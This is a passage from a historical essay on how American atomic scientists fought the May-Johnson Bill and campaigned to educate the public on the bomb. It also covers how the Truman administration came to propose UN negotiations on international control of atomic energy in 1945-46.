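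His critics also thought the bill would let a commission do almost anything, but they did not trust the commission to be wise. Drueding traces this difference to the war, when senior scientists worked closely with generals and officials for years and came to rely on their good intentions. Younger scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had mostly dealt with the Army through its rules about whom they could talk to. Los Alamos had been more open, and its scientists were more willing to believe Oppenheimer when he said that he was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm.

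The telegram damaged that trust. Anderson wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in the panel was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped." According to a popular rumor, Groves had described the bill to the panel aloud without mentioning the possibility of military control. Nobody has substantiated the rumor, but Oppenheimer's admission shows that he, at least, had endorsed a bill he did not know well.

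Arthur Compton, the panel's fourth member, did not sign the telegram, and he criticized the bill's security rules before Congress. But he also complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused the issue by taking their views to congressmen. He thought scientists who spoke about administration or politics should make clear that they did so as citizens. This was reasonable, but he and the rest of the panel had been giving the government political advice as scientists since May.

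### The lobbying in Washington

May held his hearing on October 9 and closed it after one day. Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant testified for the bill. Szilard had copies of the bill in Chicago at about the same time, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening to discuss it. Condon, Szilard and Urey called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion." Within a week, several scientists were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington, and Szilard and others had begun meeting members of Congress. The Chicago group also enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, who criticized the bill.

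The scientists' protests won a second day of hearings, on October 18. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field, and Szilard submitted the Chicago and Oak Ridge petition. Oppenheimer, who also testified, still wanted the bill to pass, but with an amendment to keep the commission from holding up scientific work.

Los Alamos was slower to commit. On October 16, Higinbotham wrote to Chicago that his colleagues were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" and had not agreed. By the end of the month, the four main sites had decided to send representatives to Washington and meet senators three times a week. Scientists came and went from Washington all autumn, and Garisto describes them wining and dining politicians.

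The scientists organized and fought the May–Johnson Bill with few resources. The federation's small office had one secretary, and Higinbotham offered to spend a year running it. The movement appealed for money by telegram and letter. Its main fundraising body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists under Albert Einstein, began work only in 1946, after the bill had stalled.

The scientists made up for this with allies and press attention. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large labor federation, all supported civilian control. In the House, Helen Gahagan Douglas of California argued that the public needed to know more before its representatives voted. The scientists fascinated reporters, who were not always kind to them. Time's *The Atomic Age* said they behaved like "the world's guilty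 men" and reported that some had talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. It also reported that May's committee, flooded with the scientists' protests, had begun to overhaul the bill.

Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, had meanwhile used a procedural maneuver to delay the bill in the Senate. The delay gave the scientists time to organize, which they needed because their federation did not yet exist when the bill entered Congress. John Snyder, who ran the government's office for returning the economy to peacetime, then gave Truman a list of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful research. According to Garisto, Truman had withdrawn his support before the end of November. The scientists could not have stopped the bill alone, but they opposed it earlier and more loudly than any other group.

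### The McMahon bill and the spy scandal

Brien McMahon, an ambitious young Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. An archival note from AIP lists eleven members, including Vandenberg and Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the May–Johnson Bill. Condon served as the committee's scientific adviser, and the senators spent much of November and December learning physics from the scientists whose work they were deciding how to regulate.

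On December 20, 1945, McMahon introduced his own bill, which gave control of fissionable material and atomic weapons to five full-time civilian commissioners, with no exception for serving officers. It also supported "the dissemination of scientific and technical information relating to atomic energy," the provision the scientists wanted most. Truman praised McMahon's "thorough and impartial" hearings in a letter to him on February 1 (Truman Library, 1946). Groves opposed the bill. According to the Atomic Archive, he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he argued that more eminent people would serve if commissioners worked part-time.

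On February 16, two weeks after Truman's letter, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Groves may also have been the source for a Washington columnist who reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

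The scandal made the scientists look like security risks, and some tried to head off suspicion by cooperating with the FBI. Higinbotham met its agents every week at a coffee shop and briefed them on the National Committee on Atomic Information, an allied group that the Bureau suspected of Communist ties. The scandal also weakened the scientists' argument that there was no secret. They could reply that the spying proved how badly secrecy worked, but a senator could just as easily conclude that the Soviets would not steal something worthless. Both had a case, since other countries' physicists understood fission well, but details of how the Americans had built the bomb could still save them time.

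Conservatives in Congress then rewrote the bill's section on information. They changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a category called restricted data. This covered all information about the design, development and manufacture of atomic weapons, whoever produced it and however they came by it. It was secret from the start unless the government chose to release it, a doctrine that lawyers later called "born secret." A physicist who worked something out without access to government files could therefore hold restricted data. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that later versions of the bill also added heavy punishments for breaking these rules. Douglas defended the original approach in the House, arguing that the American lead in weapons was temporary but that open research could keep the country ahead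 in science.

Military officers also regained some influence. An amendment by Vandenberg created a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments, to advise the commission on defense. Time's *The Congress* summed up the Senate committee's five months of argument by saying that the senators all wanted to keep the secret and disagreed only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it, although scientists insisted there wasn't one.

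The Senate passed the McMahon bill by voice vote on June 1, 1946. The bill met more resistance in the House, where the Military Affairs Committee wanted at least one officer on the commission and would have let the president appoint two. SNAC's *Correspondence Relating to the House Amendments to Senate Bill 1717* (1946) describes an archive with six inches of letters from citizens and organizations opposing these changes. The House passed its version, which included a place for one officer, by 265 votes to 79 on July 20. Senators led by Vandenberg insisted on an all-civilian commission in negotiations with the House, and Time reported that the House backed down. Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

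### What the scientists won

The scientists got the civilian commission they had asked for. All five commissioners were civilians working full-time, and one of the first five, Robert Bacher, had worked on the Manhattan Project as a physicist. But the commission's work remained largely military. The Act put "the common defense and security" above every other purpose and let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

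The scientists lost most of what they had fought for on secrecy. The National WWII Museum concludes that Congress relaxed the restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge, but the final text seems to contradict this. The May–Johnson Bill would have let a commission decide what to keep secret, whereas the McMahon Act made a whole subject secret by law and left the commission to decide what to release. The commission could choose to release a great deal, but no one could speak freely until it acted.

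While the scientists were campaigning for civilian control, the Army and Navy were also gaining influence over research by moving into the universities where the scientists worked, according to a history reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. Most of the scientists eventually had to choose between government-sponsored research and changing their profession. Groves joked that after about six months of freedom "their feet began to itch" and almost all of them came back.

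The Act, which began as an alternative to military secrecy, also ended atomic cooperation with Britain and Canada. Both countries had contributed people and technology to the wartime project and had joined the United States in calling for international control. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue this cooperation after the war, in the same secret Hyde Park document that dismissed Bohr's proposal, but the Senate had never seen their agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if the Senate had seen them, "there would have been no McMahon Act." Britain built its own bomb, and full sharing did not resume until 1958.

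### Did the fight cost them international control?

The domestic fight took up months that the scientists could have spent on international control, because their small organization, which had one secretary, could not give both subjects its full attention. The Los Alamos scientists had made international control their only issue in August 1945, but by mid-October they were arguing about the May–Johnson Bill, and Congress did not pass its replacement until July 1946. Meanwhile, the American government worked out its policy on international control and presented it to the United Nations.

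The scientists saw domestic legislation and international control as connected. The Federation of American Scientists describes its early aim as a law that would both secure civilian control and promote international cooperation. Curtis and others opposed the May–Johnson Bill partly because they expected foreign governments to read it as preparation for war. The War Department, not the scientists, chose the timing when it put the bill before Congress. If the bill had passed in October, the United States would have entered negotiations with a law that made no provision for an international agreement.

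The fight also gave the scientists much of their later influence. Before October 1945 they had a few local associations and no political experience. By the new year they had formed a federation, opened an office in Washington, and given physics lessons to senators. They probably could not have used the same months better on diplomacy, since Drueding describes international control as the goal they most wanted but least understood how to pursue. American voters pressured Congress but had no similar influence over the Soviet government.

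The way the scientists argued may have hurt them more than the time they spent. They framed the choice as "civilian or military", a simple question that women's clubs and labor unions could take up, and this helped defeat the May–Johnson Bill. But with the question framed this way, a senator could vote for both civilian control and strict secrecy and feel that he had given the scientists what they wanted.

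## The campaign to persuade the American public

While some scientists fought the May–Johnson Bill in Washington, others set out to teach the public about the bomb. Drueding finds that they expected anyone who learned the facts to reach the same political conclusions. Einstein wrote in 1946 that they must carry the facts of atomic energy "to the village square," because America's voice had to come from there.

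The scientists set out the three claims of the Los Alamos slogan (no secret, no defense, world control) in a folded leaflet called *Education for Survival*, which had sold thirty thousand copies by June 1946. They taught all three as what a citizen needed to know, although world control was a recommendation and the other two were partly forecasts.

### No secret, no defense, world control

*One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946) contained the fullest arguments for these claims. Katharine Way, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, edited it with her friend Dexter Masters, who worked for the publisher, McGraw-Hill. The contributors included Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and Szilard.

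When the scientists said there was "no secret," they meant that other countries could repeat the Army's work, not that the Army had nothing left to hide. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrial country, including the Soviet Union, would need about six years to do so. They compared what the government had published with what they privately knew a builder would need, and considered other countries' scientists and raw materials. Irving Langmuir, a chemist who had visited Moscow in June 1945, came home convinced that the Soviets were already well on their way to building a bomb.

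The claim of "no defense" would hold even if air defenses improved enormously, because a defense that shot down 90 of every 100 bombers would still let ten through. The physicist Louis Ridenour applied the same reasoning to missiles and concluded that even very expensive defenses would let some through, which was unacceptable with atomic bombs. Edward Condon pointed out that an enemy might not need aircraft, since agents could leave bombs in shipping crates, pianos or filing cabinets. He recalled that when Congress asked Oppenheimer whether any instrument could detect a bomb in a closed crate, Oppenheimer suggested a screwdriver, to open the crate.

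The scientists argued for international control mainly by ruling out the alternatives. They reasoned that other countries would soon have the bomb and that no defense could keep it from being delivered, so the only safety left was an agreement that kept everyone from building it. Proposals for such an agreement differed. Szilard proposed that scientists in every country report violations by their own governments, and that all countries give up atomic power for ten to fifteen years to make inspection easier. The columnist Walter Lippmann wanted international law to hold individuals responsible instead of states. Einstein wanted a world organization with its own army. In the last chapter of *One World or None*, the Federation of American Scientists recommended no particular plan and asked readers to keep learning, talk to their friends and write to Congress.

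The timing of *One World or None* was part of the problem. The book came out on March 18, 1946, a few days before the Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave the movement an official plan to promote. A more serious problem was that its argument by elimination left out deterrence, the possibility that two countries with atomic bombs might each be too afraid of retaliation to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), a new introduction to the book, praises its technical forecasts but observes that none of its contributors foresaw the division of the world into two hostile camps. They imagined several wary powers with shifting alliances, and they trusted deterrence much less than later governments did. The Cold War does not prove that they were wrong to distrust it, but surveys soon found that many of their readers had thought of deterrence for themselves.

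### How the scientists reached the public

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago published the first issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 1945. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, edited it for both scientists and general readers, and each issue carried an editorial on the movement's goals. The Bulletin had a circulation of about 16,000 by the end of its first year.

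To reach people who would never subscribe to such a journal, the federation joined eleven civilian organizations in November 1945 to form the National Committee on Atomic Information. The committee sent speakers and printed material to churches, unions and women's groups through those groups' existing channels. Its newsletter, Atomic Information, had a circulation of 10,000 by early April 1946 and supplied discussion guides, reading lists and cartoons. At one summer conference, three hundred young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's hearings on atomic energy. Because the committee was tax-exempt, its leaflet told people to ask Congress for a solution but not which bill to support.

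*One World or None* sold about 100,000 copies at a dollar each, an impressive number for a book that explained isotope separation, but only about one copy for every 1,400 Americans. Reviewers mostly liked it. Elmer Davis, a broadcaster who had run the government's wartime information office, found the scientists convincing about physics but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics."

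The movement hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and placed articles under famous scientists' names in *Collier's*, *Life* and *The Rotarian*. Urey, Oppenheimer, Franck and Bethe spoke on the radio during the intermissions of New York Philharmonic concerts. An animated film, *One World or None*, opened in the autumn of 1946 and played in more than twenty large cities. It overlaid a map of Chicago with circles of crosses to show how many people one bomb would kill.

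The scientists had less control over Hollywood. In October 1945, the actress Donna Reed wrote to Edward Tompkins, an Oak Ridge scientist who had taught her in high school. Their correspondence led to an MGM feature about the Manhattan Project, *The Beginning or the End*, on which the federation consulted. The scientists disliked the studio's fabrications, and the federation refused to endorse the finished film.

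Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists raised money for this campaign. In its first appeal, quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he warned that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking." He telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line May 25, 1946*. By November the committee had opened a campaign for $1 million to inform the public of "six statements of fact" about atomic energy, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). In a letter of January 1947, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) repeated that there was no secret and no defense, and added that control was possible only if the world's peoples understood the danger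 and insisted on it.

The reporter John Hersey also described the danger of the bomb in "Hiroshima," which followed six survivors and filled the entire August 31, 1946, issue of The New Yorker. In *One World or None*, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins, had instead imagined a bomb falling on New York because he thought damage to an unfamiliar city would seem remote to Americans. Hersey made Hiroshima real to readers by writing about particular people there, and he did not argue for any policy.

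It is hard to tell how much of the campaign's message reached the public. Eberhart (1947) reported in the Bulletin on surveys that social scientists had commissioned in June and August 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini, a Pacific atoll. Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb. A very large majority had read about it in newspapers and heard about it on the radio, and almost half had read about it in magazines. Fewer than one percent had learned most of what they knew from books. Books were therefore the least important source, yet they contained the campaign's best explanations, which teachers and editors may have passed on.

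### The overlap with world government

"World control" could mean an agency that inspected uranium mines or a world government, and the movement included supporters of both. *Nuclear Protest Movements* describes the same range among the movement's allies, who included pacifists and world federalists.

Scientists at Oak Ridge were especially keen on world government. According to Inkstick, an online magazine, they issued a statement on November 13, 1945, calling for international control "with teeth in it" and "above the sovereignty of nations." Four of them wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, to ask how to set up a world government and how soon. They argued that countries would have to hand over their armies and their power to declare war. More than a hundred replied, and the group compiled a report in 1947. Szilard also hoped for world government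 eventually, but he thought an arms agreement with inspection had to come first.

Within days of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, wrote an editorial titled "One World or None" that called for an international body with real power over the bomb. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that by October the magazine had decided world government was unfeasible for the time being. Its editors thought that fear of "a possible foe" was politically stronger than the more distant fear of atomic destruction.

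The association with world government probably reduced the scientists' credibility with officials somewhat. George Kennan, a State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, met members of the movement in 1946 and called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in a report that Zaidi and Dafoe quote. An inspection agency was a much smaller demand than a world state, but listeners who heard the same speakers call for both could easily dismiss both.

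### How long would the monopoly last?

The claim that there was no secret led to a testable forecast of how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. If the Soviets needed twenty years, the United States could keep its monopoly and wait for better terms, but if they needed four, it had to bargain while it still had something to give up.

Most scientists, like Franck's group, predicted that it would take a few years for another country to catch up, and Seitz and Bethe's estimate of six was on the cautious side. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* puts most expert opinion at four or five years, with Groves and Vannevar Bush as outliers at around twenty. Bush's estimate is surprising because he and Conant had told Stimson in 1944 that a capable country might catch up in three or four years. He may have changed his mind. Groves's estimate is usually given as twenty years, but Higinbotham remembered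 fifteen and Drueding gives sixty.

Groves was counting partly on good uranium ore being scarce. In 1944, the United States and Britain had set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's ore as they could, above all from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known mine. Groves thought this would leave the Soviet Union with ore too poor to use on a large scale, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Bush, Conant and Szilard, like Franck's group, believed the Soviets could find good ore, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that the project's secrecy rules stifled the three men's objections in late 1944 and early 1945.

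The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Its engineers had obtained uranium from Central Asia, eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and had learned to work with low-grade ore. The attempt to corner the uranium supply may have slowed them.

The scientists had forecast the date of the first Soviet test far better than Groves, although he had access to more secret information than almost anyone. Their reason, that foreign physicists could work out the bomb for themselves, was less clearly right, because the first Soviet bomb closely followed the Nagasaki design, which Klaus Fuchs had described to Moscow. Spying is commonly estimated to have saved the Soviets a year or two, so keeping the secrets would have delayed the test only until 1950 or 1951, still close to what Seitz and Bethe expected.

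Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian's judgment that Groves's predictions carried the most weight with the public because people assumed he knew the most. Polls from that autumn suggest otherwise. When Fortune magazine asked how long another country would need to build a bomb without American help, about two-thirds of respondents chose five years or less. They agreed less about which country would do it, with 40 percent naming Russia and 28 percent naming Germany, which had surrendered in May and was under Allied occupation.

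### What the polls found

*The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1945) compiles poll results released between October and December 1945. It includes only surveys of national cross-sections and lists them by release date, so the interviews took place somewhat earlier. Gallup, Fortune and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) all asked Americans about the bomb.

| Released in 1945 | Pollster | Question, in short | Answers |
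|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Gallup | What is the country's most important problem for the next year? | Jobs 42%; strikes 32%; controlling the bomb 2% |
| October 27 | Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making bombs, or should the United States keep it? | Security Council 17%; United States 71% |
| October 27 | Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret, or will others develop bombs? | Can keep it 22%; others will develop bombs 65% |
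| November 24 | NORC | For defense, should the country rely more on making better bombs than anyone else, or on the world organization to prevent their use? | Better bombs 43%; world organization 48% |
| December 1 | NORC | If the world organization tries to prevent their use, which would work better: a world police force with bombs, or a kind of world government that bans and inspects? | Police force 31%; world government 54% |
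| December 8 | NORC | How much danger is there of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years? | Real danger 59%; slight 24%; none 10% |

Most Americans thus wanted to keep the secret but did not expect it to last. Zaidi and Dafoe find an even sharper contrast in surveys from September 1945, when about 70 percent opposed sharing the secret and about 90 percent thought other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Gallup's October figure was 65 percent rather than 90, probably because the pollsters had asked different questions, since opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in a month.

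Poll results depended heavily on wording. The 17 percent figure came from a question about who should hold "the secret of making atomic bombs," which did not cover inspection or a ban that would also bind other countries. When NORC described an organization that would prevent every country from using the bomb, nearly half preferred it to an arms race. Offered two ways such an organization might work, a majority chose the more drastic one, which included what the pollsters called a "world-wide FBI." The public rejected "sharing the secret" but might have accepted much of what the scientists wanted if it had been described differently.

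Another October poll, which Zaidi and Dafoe also cite, found that 67 percent wanted the main powers to "agree that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon." The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* summarizes what is apparently the same result as nearly 70 percent believing that no one should ever use atomic weapons again, although the poll asked about an agreement among the main powers. Such an agreement would have required only a promise from the United States. Barnard and colleagues soon rejected this sort of agreement as unsafe.

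These polls are better evidence of the opinions the scientists faced than of what they achieved, since most of their campaign came later. Eberhart's surveys in the summer of 1946 are a fairer test. By then people had largely accepted that other countries would get the bomb. Only 2 percent said this would never happen, and 5 percent thought it would take ten years or "a long time." Fewer accepted the scientists' claim that there was no defense against the bomb. A quarter agreed, but well over a third expected Americans to develop a defense before other countries had the bomb. They reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could invent a defense too, so the scientists' prestige weakened their argument.

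The campaign had failed to persuade people to support world control. A third of Americans could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners. Just before saying so, most had told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon. Eberhart concluded that people could accept a fact without changing how they thought, and that being told again that there was no secret and no defense would not necessarily make them much more concerned.

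The Bikini tests hurt the campaign less than the scientists had feared. The first bomb, on July 1, immediately sank only two of the 73 target ships, and Drueding writes that the public came away thinking the bomb was weaker than the movement had described. Eberhart found that many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk but still thought the bomb was in a class of its own. Her surveys are the better evidence, because interviewers questioned people before and after the tests. The movement's difficulty was that people could believe in the bomb's power and still see no reason to do anything about it.

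### The argument from fear

Much of the campaign was meant to frighten people. In January 1946, Urey told readers of Collier's that he was a frightened man and was writing to frighten them. Morrison published a description of an imagined atomic attack on New York, and the animated film showed Chicago being destroyed.

In *By the Bomb's Early Light*, the historian Paul Boyer criticized the scientists' appeals to fear. He argued that fear could lead people to demand more bombs as easily as international control. Frightened people want protection, and in 1946 the most obvious protection was the atomic bomb, which only the United States had.

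A later Gallup poll fits this argument well. Time reported that the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea had fallen from 69 percent just after Hiroshima to 55 percent. Over roughly the same period, support for continuing to make bombs rose from 61 percent in May 1946 to 70 percent. The scientists' warnings cannot fully explain these changes, however, because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening at the same time. Eberhart found that people often connected their wish to keep the bomb secret with distrust of Russia.

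Her surveys also suggest that the campaign frightened fewer people than Boyer's criticism implies. Half of those questioned said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Few of the unworried thought there was no danger. Most said that worrying would not help, that they were too busy, or that it was somebody else's job. One acknowledged that the bomb could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it."

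The scientists had a reasonable answer to the charge of scaremongering. They believed the danger was real and that people could not judge a policy without knowing what the weapon did. They also thought they had answered the demand for more bombs, since a larger stockpile would neither keep other countries from building their own nor stop an attack. They therefore taught these two claims together with a third, that international control was the way out of the danger Szilard had compared to a burning theater.

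The warning that there was "no defense" against the bomb could lead people to conclusions other than the need for international control. Many of the people Eberhart's interviewers met thought the bomb would keep the peace because no government would dare to start a war in which someone might use it. Others expected peace because foreign countries were afraid of the United States. Both groups had accepted what the scientists told them about the bomb's power, and saw it as a reason to leave things as they were.

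## How the United States came to offer negotiations

In the autumn of 1945, most Americans and most members of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries. By the end of January 1946, the United States had nevertheless proposed a United Nations commission to work out international control, and the General Assembly had created it. Senior officials brought this about, though their reasons differed. They relied on the scientists' forecast of how soon other countries would have the bomb but mostly ignored their advice about diplomacy.

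### Stimson's change of mind

Secretary of War Henry Stimson pressed hardest for an early approach to the Soviet Union, although in July he had held nearly the opposite view. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam that month, Stimson doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery under any system of control until the Soviet Union gave its citizens real constitutional rights. He hoped the American head start might help bring this about. By September 11, he had decided it would not. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that the Soviets would resent a demand for such rights and that making one would reduce the chance of an agreement.

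Stimson now thought that leaving the Soviets out was the greater danger. Britain was already a partner in the bomb, so the Soviets would see two allies armed against them and start a secret arms race, if they had not already. He thought it mattered less whether they took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. He admitted that an early approach would gamble on Soviet good faith and might help them get the bomb a little sooner. But if the Americans kept negotiating about other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," he expected Soviet distrust to grow until no agreement was possible.

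Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then make the Soviets a direct offer. All three would stop making and improving bombs. The United States would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised not to use the bomb without the others' consent. They might also share the later commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join afterwards, and the United Nations last, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal that came from a debate among many small countries. He did not explain how each country would check that the others had stopped.

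### The cabinet debate

Truman's cabinet discussed the matter on September 21, Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that the United States had no secret to give away, since "the secret will give itself away." His colleagues then argued about whether to share it. Fred Vinson, the Secretary of the Treasury, asked whether the country would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that it had scrapped warships after the previous war and then stayed complacent until the Japanese attack. The Attorney General wanted to "carry a big stick." Truman pointed out that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. The notes do not record any discussion of Stimson's offer to stop making bombs.

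The notes record more support for Stimson than the Department of Energy's account, which describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic. Seven people sided with him, an eighth agreed but wanted to wait six months, and only three clearly opposed him. However, several supporters said only that they agreed, and after such a discussion it is hard to know what they were agreeing to.

The press was no better informed. *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, claimed that Truman felt justified in keeping the bomb from Stalin because Stalin had kept Soviet weapons secret during the war. But according to the cabinet notes, Truman said that relations with the Soviets were improving and that peace required mutual trust.

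Truman asked those present to write down their views. The scientists' influence is clearest in the reply from Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson. His *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson's plan for two reasons. The scientists, industrialists and officers who had made the bomb had no doubt that the Soviets could build one without help within four to twenty years, and the best-qualified scientists thought that a war fought with the weapons an arms race would produce might end civilization. Patterson added that Stimson was not proposing to tell anyone how to build a bomb. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, also thought secrecy was futile and dangerous, according to an archive's summary of his memorandum, *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The Secretary of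 the Interior went furthest, wanting the country to renounce atomic weapons and share scientific information freely, according to the same archive's *Pages 61-63 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

### Truman's message and Byrnes's objections

Truman's October 3 message to Congress asked for the domestic law that became the May–Johnson Bill and also called for international arrangements to renounce the use and development of the bomb. He relied explicitly on the scientists, and Time's *Heads Up* quoted him as saying that scientific opinion was "practically unanimous" that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign researchers could catch up with it in time. Time thought this changed the whole debate, because there was no point in arguing about sharing a secret that would not last.

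Truman had accepted Stimson's aim but not his method. He proposed to talk first with Britain and Canada and did not mention approaching the Soviet Union. Five days later, he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details and that his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, would lead negotiations.

Byrnes had tried to keep the subject out of the message. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for October 10, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, record that Byrnes had "begged" Stimson not to recommend it before he left for a conference in London. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes meant to go to London with the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference achieved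 little. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, suggests that the threat failed because the bomb was too destructive for the United States to use it to influence the political struggles of those years.

Byrnes came home with little faith in the bomb as a bargaining tool, but he was no more eager to negotiate about it. On October 10 he told his colleagues that his views were closest to those of General Groves, and that the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the postwar world to discuss cooperation. He intended to advise Truman to delay.

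### Oppenheimer's two meetings

Oppenheimer tried to change Byrnes's mind that month. Byrnes described the visit on October 23, according to minutes that the State Department also published. Oppenheimer had told him that the government should have approached Stalin a month earlier and must not wait any longer. Byrnes answered that he admired Oppenheimer's scientific work but did not believe Oppenheimer knew the facts of international affairs or was responsible for them. He said that Americans had elected Truman, and that the responsibility belonged to Truman and himself.

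Byrnes also had a more substantial argument, which identified a real weakness in the case for a quick approach. He thought any agreement would depend on free inspection at all times, yet American representatives could hardly move around or get information in Soviet-controlled Romania and Bulgaria. He asked whether inspectors would fare better in the Soviet Union itself. Oppenheimer, by Byrnes's account, "finally admitted that this situation was pretty bad."

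Patterson, who was more sympathetic, told Byrnes that men with experience of public affairs, such as Bush and Conant, were "all right," but that the "smaller fry" were restless, less stable and unsure what they wanted. He also told him that the scientists all agreed the secret of making a bomb would last only five to fifteen years, and he treated this estimate as settled.

Two days later, on October 25, Oppenheimer met Truman, a meeting described in Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, *American Prometheus* (2005). By one account, Truman asked when the Soviets would have a bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he did not know, Truman said he knew the answer was never. Oppenheimer then said he felt that he had blood on his hands. Truman gave different versions of his reply over the years, so his exact words are uncertain, but he was certainly annoyed. He told Acheson that he did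 not want to see Oppenheimer in his office again, and in a letter to Acheson the following spring he called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist.

Oppenheimer lost whatever chance he had of advising the president personally before Truman had settled his policy, but he kept his influence with lower-ranking officials. Acheson, who heard Truman's complaints, was working closely with Oppenheimer within three months. At the end of 1946, Truman himself appointed Oppenheimer to the new Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee.

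### Bush's plan and the three-power declaration

The British forced the American government to decide. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July, wrote in a memorandum on August 28 that "only a bold course can save civilization" (reproduced in *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, an online forum post). He arranged to come to Washington in November with the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. Bush thought that international policy on the bomb was in a "thoroughly chaotic condition." The Americans had no proposal ready, and Byrnes did not ask Bush to write one until November 3, a week before the talks began.

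According to the Department of Energy, Bush revived much of what he and Conant had proposed in 1944 and arranged it in three stages. First, all countries would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange information about practical matters such as industrial uses and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the inspectors would watch for diversion to weapons. The United States would give up little until it had seen how the Soviets behaved. Bush wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join the United States and Britain in proposing a UN agency to carry out the plan, though Stimson had advised against using such a large international forum.

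Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that it keep producing fissionable material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would not assemble any more into bombs. It would store the material in bars for future power plants and invite inspectors once an inspection system existed. They argued that this would show good will, because nobody could use the bars for a surprise attack. But producing the material was the hard part of making a bomb, and the United States would have kept enlarging its stock while other countries waited, and could have resumed assembly at any time.

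Bush supported the plan because he feared an arms race. Byrnes liked it because handing the subject to the United Nations spared him from negotiating directly with the Soviets about anything of substance. He also involved few people in the preparations. Bush and Groves noticed that only Byrnes and Truman would represent the United States at the first conference, and asked Byrnes to include the Secretary of War if the British brought more people to later ones. Truman also had to consider the public, and a UN commission offered voters a step toward preventing atomic war without immediately requiring the country to give away secrets.

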